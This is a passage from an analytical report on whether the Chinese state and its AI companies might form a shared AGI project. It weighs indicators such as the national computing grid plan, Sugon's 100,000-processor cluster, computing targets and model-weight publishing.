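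National importance does not reliably protect a company from state interference. Alibaba was one of China's most successful companies in 2020, when regulators halted the listing of its affiliate Ant. The more officials value an AI company, the more they may care about who owns it, which chips it buys and what it publishes. Moonshot is already giving up its Cayman Islands holding company under such pressure. This kind of interference seems more likely than an order to stop pursuing AGI, though a serious accident or heavy job losses could change that.

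### What a shared AGI project would look like

If the state adopted the companies' goal, the two would probably have to combine resources that they now control separately. An observer could look for four changes:

1. The State Council or a Party commission names AGI as a goal and gives an agency a budget and a deadline.
2. Officials reserve very large computing clusters for one or two developers.
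3. Researchers from competing companies join a single team.
4. The leading laboratories stop publishing the weights of their best models.

The first would be almost conclusive on its own. The others would be convincing only if several happened together, because they could have different causes. Companies also merge to save money, and they keep models private to earn more from them.

By late 2026 the clearest change was in computing. In July Gao Wen of Pengcheng Lab presented a plan for a national computing grid at the AI conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reported its three stages. The first lists the country's computing resources in one database, which Gao said was about 70% complete. In the second, over the next five years, the grid should begin to coordinate work among selected participants, at first within companies or between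 partners. The last would let users run work on any provider's machines without knowing where the machines are, and could take one or two decades.

This pools computing, but it doesn't resemble an AGI project. Listing a chip in a database doesn't give anyone the right to use it, and the plan is meant to make computing as easy to buy as electricity. The schedule would also be too slow to help much if a laboratory hoped to build AGI within five years.

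At the same conference, Sugon, a state-backed server maker, announced that it had completed a cluster of 100,000 AI processors built entirely with Chinese technology, about 100 times the size the industry ministry had asked for in 2023. The ministry now wants clusters of up to 100,000 processors for the most ambitious projects, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). A developer with sole use of such a cluster could train a far larger model than the ministry had in mind in 2023.

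The national target for AI computing allows growth to slow sharply. The ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), up from 2,180 in June 2026, which requires growth of about 40% a year. Capacity grew by 177% in the year to June, and at that rate China would reach the target around the end of 2027. If the ministry were racing to AGI, it would probably have chosen a target that required faster growth.

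The other three changes hadn't visibly happened. AGI isn't the stated purpose of the announced computing plans, and no public report describes a national AGI programme with its own budget. Moonshot was still publishing its weights in November. The leading companies still compete for the same chips and researchers. Liang complained to investors that China has far too many developers of foundation models, which divides resources and duplicates work. He expected many to give up when they found that the business wasn't very profitable, and he said nothing about the government merging them.
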